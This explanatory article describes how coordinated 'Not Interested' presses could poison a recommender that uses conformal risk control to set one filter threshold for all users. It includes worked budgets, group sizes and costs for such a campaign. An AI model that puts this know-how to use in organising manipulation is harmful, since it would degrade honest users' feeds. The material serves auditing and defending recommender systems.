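# Coordinated poisoning of "Not Interested" feedback in recommendation systems

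## What "Not Interested" reports are and how recommendation systems use them

A recommendation system is software that chooses which few videos, posts or products to show each person from a collection too large for anyone to browse. It relies largely on behaviour, such as how long someone watches a clip. Most large platforms also let people reject a recommendation with a button labelled "Not Interested", "Do not recommend" or "See less like this", depending on the app.

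In coordinated poisoning, a group of users agrees to press "Not Interested" to change what other people see. This can work only if the platform pools feedback from many users. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) proposed a recommender that uses everyone's presses to decide how strictly to filter everyone's feed. Eight months later, *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) simulated what a coordinated group could do to that recommender. The recommender is a research design, and the second paper describes itself as an audit before deployment.

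Here a report means a press of "Not Interested" or a similar button, which expresses only that the user would rather not see that item. A rule-violation flag is a separate complaint that content breaks the platform's rules, and it can lead moderators to review an item or remove it for everyone. Reports are binary, with a 1 or a 0 recorded for each item a user has seen.

### Filtering first, then ranking

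The recommender in both studies first filters out items that a user seems likely to report, then ranks the rest and shows the user the top of the list. For the filter, a model gives each item a risk score, r(i,u), which is the predicted probability that user u will report item i. The filter keeps an item only if 1 − r(i,u) is at least λ, a threshold between 0 and 1, so a higher λ removes more items. A second model, the ranker, estimates how relevant each item is to the user, for instance how much of a video that person will watch.

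For example, four videos, A, B, C and D, have relevance scores of 9, 7, 6 and 2 and risk scores of 0.30, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01. With λ at 0.90, the filter drops A because its 1 − r is only 0.70, and the user sees B, C and D in that order. If λ rises to 0.97, the filter also drops C, leaving B and D, and this user hardly wants D. If the platform applies one λ to everybody, people who have never pressed the button also lose videos like C.

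Two standard measures put a number on the loss. Both run from 0 to 1 and compare the first 20 recommendations with the items the user turned out to want. Recall@20 is the share of the wanted items that appear anywhere among the 20. The other measure, nDCG@20 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), also takes account of position:

nDCG@20 = DCG@20 / (highest DCG@20 that any ordering could reach), where DCG@20 = Σ relⱼ / log₂(j + 1) for places j = 1 to 20

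In the simplest version, relⱼ is 1 if the user wanted the item in place j and 0 otherwise. A wanted item then scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.25 in fifteenth.

If a user wanted three videos and the list contains two of them, in places 1 and 3, Recall@20 is 2/3, or 0.67. Those two videos score a total of 1.5, and a perfect list, with all three at the top, would score 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so nDCG@20 is about 0.70. If the same two videos were in places 10 and 15 instead, Recall@20 would still be 0.67, but nDCG@20 would drop to 0.25.

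### Where a report takes effect

A "Not Interested" report most obviously affects the feed of the person who submitted it. The platform hides the item and, if the feature works, shows that person less content like it. A coordinated group gains nothing from this effect, since its members change only their own recommendations.

Reports can also enter the data on which a platform trains models that serve all its users. These models learn from many people's reports what a given kind of user tends to reject, so one person's report can change the predictions for someone else. A recent example is *CoNRec* (2026), which applies a large language model to negative feedback. *CoNRec* argues that inverting a model of likes is not enough to predict dislikes, because a missing like usually means indifference. Its designers also had to prevent long histories of positive behaviour from obscuring the few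 negative signals. De Toni and colleagues encountered the same scarcity in 2025. Two of the models they tried, SiReN and SIGFormer, learn from negative as well as positive feedback. Both had to remove or replace more items than two models that do not learn from negative feedback to achieve the same reduction in unwanted content. De Toni and colleagues attribute this to the data containing too few reports to learn from.

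Finally, a platform can turn reports into a single number that applies to all users, such as a count of reports above which it demotes an item, or a threshold like λ. In De Toni and colleagues' design, the platform uses past reports to set λ so that the average share of reported items in a list stays under a chosen limit. (X's published ranking weights give negative reactions a related role.) Recomputing a threshold also takes far fewer resources than retraining a model, as De Toni and colleagues point out in the 2026 study, so new reports can affect other users' feeds without retraining.

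### Why people press the button

In interviews, users gave many reasons for pressing "Not Interested" besides a simple lack of interest. For *Why Social Media Users Press "Not Interested"*, Hong (2025) interviewed 28 people who had used Instagram's button more than twelve times in the past year, and reviewed their saved history of presses with them. Some wanted to avoid sexual, violent or discriminatory posts. Others worried about what a friend or stranger would conclude from glancing at their screen. One participant had pressed it on posts about a personality type because an ex-girlfriend had that type.

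*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of people who use the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin, found that marking a post "Not interested" was the most common kind of explicit feedback, reported by 21 participants. They often pressed the button on items they did not dislike, such as dance challenges that had been fun until there were too many of them, mediocre posts, and craft videos that one person watched "almost as if I am mesmerized" and then regretted. One participant saw it as a way to get a more varied feed. Because a count of presses includes those made out of boredom or embarrassment as well as offence, a high count is weak evidence that an item is harmful.

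Most of Hong's participants valued the button because they believed it affected only their own feed. They contrasted it with "Dislike", which might hurt the creator, and with a rule-violation flag, which might get someone punished. Using their button presses to filter other people's feeds would go against that belief.

Some participants did want a wider effect, though. One pressed the button on pictures of celebrities with unrealistic bodies, hoping that other people would also see fewer of them, and thought flagging the pictures as rule violations would be too severe. Another, fed up, would scroll through the feed looking for unwanted posts and pressing the button on all of them to "beat the algorithm". An honest user can therefore produce a burst of reports that looks much like a campaign from the platform's side. Hong recruited only frequent users, partly through Korean university communities,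 so the interviews cannot show how common such behaviour is.

### Whether it works for them

Many users have doubts about the "Not Interested" button. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports interviews with 15 people. Of these, 12 were unhappy at not knowing whether the platform processed their feedback, 13 found the options too vague, and 11 feared that content they wanted to hide temporarily would disappear permanently.

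Early tests of YouTube's "Not interested" button gave conflicting results. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had automated accounts watch 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then try over 40 rounds to clear that topic from the homepage. Pressing "Not interested" cut the topic's share of homepage recommendations by 88% on average, more than any other method they tried, but did not significantly change the recommendations beside a playing video. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) studied 22,722 volunteers recruited by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. For these users, the button prevented only 11% of bad recommendations, compared with 43% for "Don't recommend channel".

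Differences in method make the gap less surprising. The automated accounts pressed the button whenever they found an unwanted video and watched nothing in between, while real people press it occasionally and keep watching videos. The measures also differed. Liu and colleagues measured how much of a homepage one topic took up, while Mozilla measured how often YouTube recommended something similar to a video the user had already rejected. The 88% figure is rough because it is based on five accounts per topic and ten recommendations from each account.

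The newest test, on TikTok's mobile app, is *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave accounts a strong interest in one topic, copied each account's viewing history onto fresh accounts, and had the copies respond to the topic in different ways over the next 200 videos. In a first trial with cooking, the topic filled 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no such history. The researchers then ran fifteen longer trials, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Pressing "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in most of them, but skipping worked just as well in two trials on cooking, two on fitness and one on betting.

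The effect did not always last. When accounts stopped pressing the button and started watching the topic again, it returned in two of the five cooking runs, two of the five fitness runs and one of the five betting runs. Among accounts that had only skipped the topic before watching it again, it returned in five, four and two runs, respectively. This is not clearly a fault, because someone whose tastes had changed would want the topic to return. Kaplan told Northeastern Global News (2026) that people should use the button because it is generally better than swiping past, but that some will still find their feeds full of what they rejected. TikTok had not replied to the outlet's request for comment when the article appeared.

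People also have to find the button. On TikTok, it is in the "Share" menu or appears after a long press. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults and found that 44% did not know YouTube had one.

### How rare reports are

The best public evidence on how often people report comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains the app's logs from 8 April to 8 May 2022. In the second half of that month, the researchers inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds to record reactions to items that the ranker would not have picked. They recorded 12 kinds of response, including one named "hate". The full dataset covers 27,285 users, about 32 million videos and 322 million ordinary recommendations. These users were selected from more than 200,000 because they had been shown at least ten of the random videos,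 so the data probably over-represents heavy viewers.

De Toni and colleagues used these logs in 2025 to study reporting. They counted presses of both "Do not recommend" and "Report", so their count includes some rule-violation flags and, if anything, overstates how often people press "Not Interested". Even so, only about 29% of users pressed either button at least once during the month. The researchers excluded all other users, along with advertisements and clips of zero length. The remaining 7,601 users divide as follows.

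| Share of the videos seen that the user reported | Number of users | Share of the 7,601 users |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 4,569 | 60.1% |
| 0.1% to under 0.3% | 1,909 | 25.1% |
| 0.3% to under 1% | 827 | 10.9% |
| 1% or more | 296 | 3.9% |

The median user in this set watched 4,623 videos in the month. For someone who watched that many, the top row means fewer than five presses and the bottom row means at least 46. Roughly one in ninety of all users, including those who never pressed, is in the bottom row.

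A footnote in the 2026 study by De Toni and colleagues cites the 2025 paper for a far lower figure, an average reporting rate of about 0.002% per user. That figure is too low to fit the table. Even if every user reported at the lowest rate in their row, the average would be about 0.097% among reporting users and 0.028% among all users, including those who reported nothing. The second number is still fourteen times the footnote's. The footnote may present a fraction as a percentage, since 0.002 is 0.2%, which would fit the table for reporting users.

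Viewing time cannot replace these scarce "Not Interested" presses. De Toni and colleagues compared how much of each video people watched and found much the same pattern for reported and unreported videos, with one peak near zero, where people swipe away at once, and another near full length. People quite often watch a video to the end and then ask not to see it again. The researchers still suggest very short viewing as an early sign of unwanted content, but it can be only a weak sign on its own because unreported videos have the same peak near zero.

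Kuaishou showed about 8% of these users a video again after they had reported it. A similar share reported a video only the second time they saw it, and the average viewing time for those videos rose from half a second on the first viewing to almost eleven seconds on the second. Many of these people had probably swiped past too quickly the first time to object.

Most users never send a "Not Interested" report, so a platform that relies on these reports to learn what its users object to has good reason to pool them. But when it averages reporting rates, one person who reports 1% of what they see counts as much as ten people who each report 0.1%, and a user who never reports anything is counted as zero.

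## How reports set a filter threshold shared by all users

In the recommender that De Toni and colleagues proposed in 2025, the risk target α is the limit on reported items. The platform looks for the lowest threshold λ that meets this limit, so that the filter removes as few welcome videos as possible. It does this with conformal risk control, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for any prediction system with a setting that makes its output more cautious.

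### The risk of a list

The method needs a number for how unwelcome a list of recommendations is. De Toni and colleagues use the share of the list that the user reports:

risk of a list = reported items in the list / all items in the list

One reported video in a list of 20 gives a risk of 0.05. A reported video at the top counts the same as one in twentieth place, which many people never reach. De Toni and colleagues list this among the limitations of their design.

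To choose λ, the platform has to estimate the risk at thresholds it has never used. It therefore keeps back some past data, the calibration set, which contains what each of Q users saw and which of those items they reported. For each candidate threshold, the platform rebuilds every calibration user's list as the filter would have left it, then looks up the reports. The average of the Q risks is R̂(λ):

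R̂(λ) = (R₁(λ) + R₂(λ) + … + R_Q(λ)) / Q

Each user has the same weight in this average, whether they watched a hundred videos or ten thousand. The platform then applies the following rule:

λ̂ = inf{λ : (Q/(Q+1))·R̂(λ) + 1/(Q+1) ≤ α}

The hat on λ̂ marks a value estimated from data, and "inf" (infimum) here means the lowest threshold that meets the condition in the braces. The condition is easier to read in this equivalent form:

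(R₁(λ) + R₂(λ) + … + R_Q(λ) + 1) / (Q + 1) ≤ α

The left side is the average risk of Q + 1 people. The extra person is the next user the platform will serve. Nobody knows yet what this user will report, so their risk is set to 1, the worst possible value, as if they had reported everything on their list.

The allowance for the extra person shrinks as the calibration set grows. It adds 0.2 to the left side with four calibration users, but only 0.00025 with 4,000. Even 0.00025 can be too large, because reports are so rare. If users report 0.2% of an unfiltered list and the platform wants to cut that by 90%, α is 0.0002. That is less than the allowance with 4,000 users, so no threshold can pass even if the calibration users report nothing, and the method sets λ to its maximum.

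### A worked example

This example uses four calibration users, lists of four videos, and candidate thresholds of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. With so few users the allowance is large, so the example needs an unrealistically high target, α = 0.30.

One of the users, Ana, has four videos at the top of her list, with risk scores r of 0.15, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.03. She reported the first and the last. A threshold of 0.80 keeps all four, so her risk is 2/4. At 0.90, the filter removes the first two because their values of 1 − r, 0.85 and 0.88, are below the threshold. The platform replaces them with repeated safe items, which are videos she has already watched and did not report, and her risk falls to 1/4. At 0.95, the filter also removes the third video, which she had not reported, so her risk stays at 1/4. The fourth video remains at all three thresholds because the model wrongly rated it as very safe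 for her.

The same steps for the other three users complete the table.

| Threshold λ | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average R̂(λ) | (Sum + 1) / 5 | At most 0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | Yes |

The platform chooses 0.90, the lowest threshold that passes. Without the extra person, it would have chosen 0.80, where the average of 0.25 is below the target. The 0.90 threshold applies to everyone on the platform, including Dev, who reported nothing, and people outside the calibration set.

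### Why expected risk stays within the target

In a proof of a few lines, Angelopoulos and colleagues compare the platform's threshold with one the platform could choose if it already knew what the next user would report.

With that knowledge, the platform would have Q + 1 complete records and could pick λ*, the lowest threshold at which their average risk is at most α. The real rule replaces the next user's risk with 1, which is at least as high as the true value. Any threshold that passes the real rule therefore also keeps the average true risk of all Q + 1 records at or below α, so λ̂ cannot be lower than λ*. If risk never rises as λ rises, the next user's risk is no higher at λ̂ than at λ*.

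The last step uses exchangeability, the assumption that calibration users and future users could swap places without changing the statistics. Given the Q + 1 records, the next user is equally likely to be the owner of any one of them. Since λ* depends only on the records and not on who owns which, the next user's expected risk at λ* is simply the average over all of them. Together, the steps give:

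E[risk of next user at λ̂] ≤ E[risk of next user at λ*] = E[average risk of all Q + 1 users at λ*] ≤ α

The theorem also requires that the strictest threshold keep every user's risk within α, which holds if the list then contains only safe items or is empty. Another condition, right-continuity, ensures that the infimum itself passes the test. A platform that tries a finite set of thresholds can ignore this condition.

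The guarantee holds even when the model predicts reports poorly, because the platform measures risk from actual reports. In the 2026 study by De Toni and colleagues, the average risk score was about 0.6 for two groups of Kuaishou videos that users reported only about 0.2% of the time, so the scores were useless as probabilities. But if the model cannot separate unwanted videos from welcome ones, the filter has to remove many more of both to reach the same target.

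Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the rule is not much stricter than necessary. If users' risks are independent and do not tend to jump at the same threshold, expected risk is at least α − 2/(Q+1). In one test, they wanted a model to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels in medical images. With 1,000 calibration images, the model missed 9.87% on average over 1,000 random splits of the data. For rare reports, the margin of 2/(Q+1) is larger relative to the target. With 4,000 calibration users it is 0.0005, half of a target of 0.001.

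### What can break the guarantee

Exchangeability fails if the calibration users differ systematically from the people the platform later serves. If the platform dropped all frequent reporters from the calibration set, λ would be lower, and the average risk across the whole population could then exceed α. De Toni and colleagues therefore say in the 2026 study that a platform must calibrate on its full user population. Exchangeability can also fail over time. The 2025 design assumes that what people find unwanted stays stable, and the paper describing it recommends updating the threshold periodically as new data arrives.

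The other requirement is that risk must not rise as λ increases. If it can, a threshold may pass because the calibration users happened to have low risks at that setting, even though the next user has a high one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for some risks that rise and fall as λ increases, the expected risk can be arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever the target.

Their remedy is to replace each user's risk at λ with the highest risk that user has at λ or any stricter setting. The adjusted risk can't rise as the setting gets stricter, so the guarantee returns. But if the original risk was far from steadily falling, the adjusted risk stays high for longer and the platform filters more than it needs to. *Learn then Test* (2021) instead treats each candidate threshold as a statistical hypothesis to test on the calibration data, and does not require falling risk.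 De Toni and colleagues mention this as a possible extension.

### An average over users

Even when every condition is met, the guarantee holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this average is over both the calibration data and the new case. In a recommender, that means averaging over the calibration sets the platform might have collected and the people it might serve.

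An average over users can hide very unequal experiences. Suppose α is 0.05, and out of 1,000 users, 900 report nothing while 100 report half of the videos they see. The average risk is exactly 0.05, so the system meets its target, but this doesn't guarantee a low risk for each user.

The 10% limit applies to the average over calibration sets, so a single set can produce a threshold that is too low. In the polyp test, the mean across the splits was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits will have gone over 10%.

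De Toni and colleagues suggest that users could set α themselves, for instance by asking for 25% less unwanted content. The platform can calculate the threshold λ for each possible request in advance, but it does so from everyone's reports. A person who asks for a 25% reduction therefore gets the threshold that achieves it for the average user, and their own reduction may be much larger or smaller.

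### When filtering empties the list

Earlier recommenders of this type only removed items. For example, in *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees*, Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues (2022) gave any ranking model a guarantee on its false discovery rate, the expected share of returned items that are not good recommendations. De Toni and colleagues prove that a platform that can only remove items may have to remove all of them.

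The paper's example has four items and a filter that keeps every item with a relevance score of at least λ. Item D scores 5, while A, B and C score 1 each, but the user reports only D. With a target risk of 0.1, the full list fails because its risk is 1/4. Any λ above 1 and up to 5 leaves only D, for a risk of 1. A λ above 5 removes D but leaves the list empty. The same thing can happen with a separate risk score when the model gives its safest rating to an item that the user reports.

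The example also reveals a gap in the theory, because the risk rises from 0.25 to 1 before dropping to zero as λ increases. Removing items cannot increase the number of reported items still available, but it can increase their share of the list when the removed items are harmless. De Toni and colleagues define risk as that share, so their argument that removing items cannot increase risk does not hold. They acknowledge in a footnote that the order of the items can break this condition, and they recommend an adjustment that uses the highest risk at any stricter setting. A platform that wants the formal guarantee should treat that adjustment as necessary.

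### Filling the gaps with familiar videos

De Toni and colleagues keep lists full by repeating safe items, as in Ana's case. People do return to things they have seen, and on Kuaishou 2.6% of the videos users watched were repeats. For videos that users reported neither time, average viewing time rose from 2.7 seconds on the first viewing to 10.5 seconds on the second.

A repeated video is safe only if the user will not report it on this second viewing. The paper states this condition as Property 1. There must be some measure, such as viewing time, and some cut-off, such that

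P(user reports the item now | no report the first time, measure above the cut-off) = 0

On Kuaishou, users reported 0.11% of repeated videos the second time they were shown, after not reporting them the first time. In at least three quarters of these cases, the first viewing time was zero, so requiring a viewing time above zero removes most of the unsafe repeats. Stricter cut-offs do not always help. When De Toni and colleagues required users to have watched at least half of a video, the probability of a later report rose slightly, because fewer repeats remained and a few users had watched a video for a long time the first time but still reported it later. On real data, the probability gets close to zero but does not reach it.

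The complete procedure for one user has five steps:

1. Look up the threshold λ̂ that belongs to the chosen target.
2. Keep the items whose 1 − r(i,u) is at least λ̂.
3. Collect the videos that this user watched beyond the cut-off and did not report.
4. Add these repeated safe items to the items that survived the filter.
5. Have the ranker order the combined pool, and show the top k.

Sorting the items takes most of the computing time, and a recommender has to do that anyway.

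Filling should also help with the falling-risk condition. If a safe repeat replaces each video the filter removes, the list keeps its length and the number of reported videos on it cannot rise. De Toni and colleagues state a similar result for the combined pool but omit the proof, and the result is not true in general. When the filter removes a harmless new video from the pool, reported videos make up a larger share of what remains. The ranker may also fill the free place with another new video, which the user may report.

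New users are another difficulty because they have no viewing history. De Toni and colleagues suggest asking them to choose some videos. A user with too few safe repeats gets a list shorter than k.

### The test on Kuaishou data

The 2025 experiment used the KuaiRand logs from Kuaishou. To have enough repeats, the researchers kept only videos that at least one person had watched twice or more, which left 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and over 3 million viewings. They set aside the repeat viewings and randomly divided the rest into 70% for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. Each recommendation list had 20 places.

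The researchers compared four scoring models for the filter. SiReN and SIGFormer learn from reports, while LightGCL and GFormer do not. A simple neural network then ranked the videos that passed the filter by how much of each one the user would probably watch. The researchers ran every experiment ten times, both with removal alone and with repeated safe items. A safe item could be repeated only if its first viewing time was above zero.

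Under both strategies, all four models reduced unwanted videos in the lists in the test data by at least as much as each target required. Removal alone often took out more than required.

However, the random split makes this a fairly easy test. Viewings from the same people and the same month could fall into any of the three parts, so exchangeability was close to guaranteed. A live platform calibrates on past behaviour and applies the result to new users, new videos and changing tastes. The experiment does not show how well the targets would hold under those conditions.

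The two strategies differed more in list quality. With removal alone, nDCG@20 fell steeply as the target became stricter, because fewer videos were left to recommend. Filling the places with repeats kept it higher, though it still declined. Part of that decline may come from a shortcut in the experiment. The ranker reused the original viewing time for repeats instead of scoring them again, and that time may be a poor guide to how much someone wants to rewatch a video. Recall@20 fell under both strategies because the filter also removes new videos that the user would have wanted, and repeats cannot make up for that loss.

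When asked to remove all unwanted content, the system had to remove or replace every item on the list. Some lists then had fewer than 20 videos because the system ran out of safe repeats.

The researchers also tested whether the viewing-time cut-off was necessary, using LightGCL, the model that needed the fewest repeats. Without a cut-off, the lists contained more unwanted videos than the target allowed, because the calibration had treated repeats as free of risk but users reported some of them in the test data. Requiring a first viewing time above zero was enough to bring the results back within the target. Cut-offs at 50% and 100% of a video's length also worked but left fewer repeats and shorter lists, so this experiment gives little reason to choose a stricter cut-off.

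All of these results come from one platform. An extended version of the paper adds a second dataset, Yambda-500m, in which users of a music-streaming service mark songs they dislike. *From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations*, a notice of newly accepted articles in *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, reports that the method reduced unwanted content by a controllable amount on both datasets.

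### How honest heavy reporters move the threshold

The shared threshold responds most to the people who report most, even when everyone is honest. Suppose Eva, who dislikes much of what she sees, replaces Dev in the worked example. Her risks at the three thresholds are 0.50, 0.25 and 0. At 0.90, the four risks now sum to 0.75, and (0.75 + 1)/5 is 0.35, which is over the target, so the platform has to raise the threshold to 0.95. Ana then loses the video with a risk score of 0.07, although she had not reported it and her behaviour has not changed.

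De Toni and colleagues found signs of this effect in the Kuaishou data. They split users by whether they had reported at least 0.1% of the videos they saw. For some targets, the low-reporting group got a larger reduction in unwanted videos than the high-reporting group, while nDCG@20 was about the same for both. The researchers conclude that high-reporting users influence λ disproportionately and may make the filter too strict for everyone. Low-reporting users could have had the same guarantee with fewer changes to their lists.

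The experiment did not measure that influence directly, which would have required recalibrating without the high-reporting users and comparing the thresholds. But the distribution of reporting rates on Kuaishou makes the conclusion plausible. About 40% of the users who reported anything were in the high-reporting group. Even if each of them had the lowest rate in their row of the earlier table, and the other 60% all reported at the full 0.1%, the group would still account for about 62% of the total when the platform adds up everyone's rates. The group also includes many people who would not think of themselves as frequent reporters, because its cut-off is only one video in a thousand.

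Repeated safe items could strengthen the effect over time. A stricter filter shows people more videos they have already watched. If they report these out of boredom, the next calibration measures a higher average risk, λ rises again, and the lists fill with even more repeats. In the 2026 study, De Toni and colleagues warn that a small group of frequent reporters acting in good faith could push the whole system towards stricter filtering in this way. Nobody has yet tested this on a live platform. The Kuaishou logs cannot be used to confirm it or rule it out, because the recommender those users had did not respond to reports by showing more repeats.

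## How a small group uses up the shared risk budget

Eva raised everyone's threshold by disliking much of what she saw. A coordinated group can raise it on purpose, even if its members don't dislike anything they report.

### What the group does

In the attack that De Toni and colleagues studied in 2026, K of the Q calibration users belong to the group. They agree in advance on what to report, such as a list of videos or everything with a certain tag. Members press "Not Interested" on those items when they appear in their own feeds. Each member can act alone, at any time before the next calibration, so one public post with instructions could organise them all. The researchers cite campaigns that spread in this loose way, such as #TulsaFlop on TikTok and the harassment campaign #GamerGate.

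Older attacks on recommenders, known as shilling or profile injection, use fake accounts with invented ratings and histories. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, consider attackers who manipulate both training and calibration data. A group that uses only the "Not Interested" button has much less power. It can choose which of the items shown to its members to report, but it cannot edit anyone else's record. In De Toni and colleagues' simulation, the ranker and the risk model also stay fixed, and the platform recalculates only λ.

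A group that is small as a share of users may still need millions of accounts. If a platform picks 4,000 calibration users at random, a group must make up about 1% of all users to have about 40 members chosen. On an app with 300 million daily users, that means 3 million accounts. A group of 40 friends would almost certainly have no members in the calibration set.

Hiring a large group might still be affordable. De Toni and colleagues cite prices of $0.80 to $3.00 per 100 real people who will interact with chosen profiles. At those rates, 3 million accounts would cost $24,000 to $90,000. But the prices are for small orders and a different task, so they do not show that anyone could hire millions of people to press "Not Interested".

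### How the budget runs out

With a group in the calibration set, the platform's rule for choosing λ becomes:

honest users' summed risk + group's summed risk + 1 ≤ α(Q + 1)

The right side is a fixed budget. The 1 on the left is the allowance for the next user, and everyone in the calibration set shares the rest.

Suppose honest users report 0.30% of the items in unfiltered lists and the platform wants to cut this by 25%, so α is 0.225%. With 4,000 calibration users, the budget is 9.0, or 8.0 after the allowance. In lists of 20, each reported item adds 0.05 to the sum, so 8.0 corresponds to 160 reported items. If everyone is honest, the unfiltered lists contain 240, and the filter has to remove a third of them. (The allowance is why this is more than the 25% the platform wanted.)

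Suppose 40 of the 4,000 users are group members, and each has reported 2 of the 20 items on their list. The group risk r_adv is 0.1, and the group uses 40 × 0.1 = 4.0 of the budget. That leaves 4.0 for the 3,960 honest users, so the filter has to remove about two thirds of the items they would report. If each member has reported 4 of the 20 items, the group uses 8.0, which leaves less than a single reported item would use.

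| Group members | Average reports per member's list of 20 | Budget used by the group | Left for honest users | Highest average risk for honest calibration users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 8.0 | 0.200% |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 0.192% |
| 40 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.101% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.111% |
| 40 | 4 | 8.0 | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 8.0 | 0.002 | almost 0 |

How much of the budget a group uses depends on the number of members multiplied by their average risk, so a larger group can use the same amount with each member reporting less. Four hundred people who report 1% of their lists use as much as 40 who report 10%. The larger group would be harder to notice, since some honest users on Kuaishou also report 1% or more of what they see. De Toni and colleagues cap the reporting rate at 10% in their simulation because a platform would probably detect and remove anyone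 who reported much more. The last two rows exceed that cap.

Stricter targets make the attack easier. At 2 reports per list, it takes 80 members to use up the 8.0 left after the allowance. If the platform wanted to halve unwanted content instead, α would be 0.15%, only 5.0 would be left, and 50 members would be enough.

The honest users do see fewer unwanted videos than the platform promised, but they also lose more welcome ones.

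These figures assume α is fixed. A platform might instead recalculate α as 75% of the risk it measures in unfiltered lists. The group's reports would then raise α too, so the attack would still work, but each report would do much less damage. With 40 members at 2 reports each, α would rise to about 0.298%, leaving 6.9 for honest users instead of 4.0. At 4 reports each, honest users would have 5.9 left instead of nothing.

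### When reported items drop out of the list

The subtraction holds only while the reported items pass the filter. Once λ exceeds 1 − r(i,u), the filter removes item i from member u's rebuilt list, so the item uses no budget.

The example below uses invented sums for the honest users, and the total must be at most 8.0. The last three columns give the combined total for honest users and 40 group members, depending on what each member reported.

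| Threshold λ | Honest users alone | Members report 2 items with risk score 0.25 | Members report 2 items with risk score 0.05 | Members report 4 items with risk score 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| 0.80 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.90 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| 0.96 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chosen λ | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Reports on items with a risk score of 0.25 raise λ only from 0.70 to 0.80, because at 0.80 the filter has already removed those items. Reports on items with a score of 0.05 count until λ exceeds 0.95. If each member reports four of these lower-scoring items, no threshold stays within the risk budget until the filter removes all of them, so the platform ends up at 0.96. The group's reports use none of the budget at 0.96, but they keep λ there because they would count again if it fell to 0.90.

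The risk scores of the reported items therefore limit how much of the shared budget the group can use up. They are also why honest users in the last column keep a summed risk of 1.5, although the simple subtraction left them with zero.

An item must also rank in the rebuilt top 20 to count toward a member's risk. A member with a reporting rate γ of 10% has a risk of 0.1 only if the reported items are as common in the rebuilt top 20 as they were in the feed. If the ranker puts most of them below twentieth, the member's risk is lower.

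Repeated calibration might let a patient group raise λ in steps without knowing any risk scores. Once λ has risen, every new video in a member's feed has passed the stricter filter, so only a still higher λ would remove whatever the member reports next. But a platform that retrains its risk model might learn to predict the members' reports, and the filter would then remove those items from their lists earlier. De Toni and colleagues calculate thresholds from a fixed log, so their simulation tests neither possibility.

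### Why a few strong signals outweigh many weak ones

In the worked example, a member who reports 2 of 20 items adds as much risk as 33 average honest users. Earlier research on algorithmic collective action found that small groups have the most influence where everyone else's signal is weak. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues introduced the theory in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). They had in mind groups such as gig workers, who change their own data so that a platform's algorithm treats them better.

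In their model, a share β of the training data comes from the group and the rest from everybody else. The members add a signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and attach a label of their choice. They succeed if the trained model later gives that label to anyone whose data contains the signal. For a classifier that fits the data perfectly, the success rate is at least

1 − ((1 − β)/β) · ξ · Δ

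Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and Δ is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the group's label on such data. Suppose Δ is 0.5 and the group wants to succeed 90% of the time. If the signal occurs in 0.1% of ordinary data, a group that makes up 0.5% of the population is large enough. If the signal occurs in 10%, the formula requires a group that makes up a third of the population. An imperfect classifier adds error terms to the formula, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in a 2024 revision.

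Researchers tested the theory with a language model that predicts skills from résumés. Group members who inserted a small dash every 20 words and changed the label could reliably control the model's output with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. Members who could change only the text needed about 10% of the résumés in the target class to get their label among the predicted skills, and they could not reliably make it the top prediction. But these members succeeded far more often when the researchers replaced some of the training labels with random ones, which weakened the competing patterns.

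Honest users send few "Not Interested" reports, so here too the group's reports have little competition. The mechanism is simpler, though, because λ depends on an average and no model has to learn an association. Each additional member uses the same amount of budget until the budget runs out or the filter removes the reported items.

The closest earlier experiment on recommenders is about promoting a song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who insert one song into playlists they already own. Like members who use only the ordinary button, the fans are real users with real histories. They may make only one edit per playlist, so that the playlists remain enjoyable. The researchers trained a recommender from the streaming service Deezer on a public set of Spotify playlists and measured the amplification:

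amplification = (share of users recommended the song − that share without the campaign) / share of playlists changed

An amplification of 1 means the group's influence is proportional to its size. With as few as 60 playlists, fans reached an amplification of up to 25. They did this by choosing the song's position carefully, for example right after a rare song, where a single placement could outweigh the existing data. Putting the song in the same position in every playlist achieved very little.

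If we divide the effect by the group's share in the same way, a 1% group that halves the honest users' budget has 50 times the influence its size would suggest. But a group that raises λ changes the filter for every item and every user, whereas the fans left most other recommendations intact.

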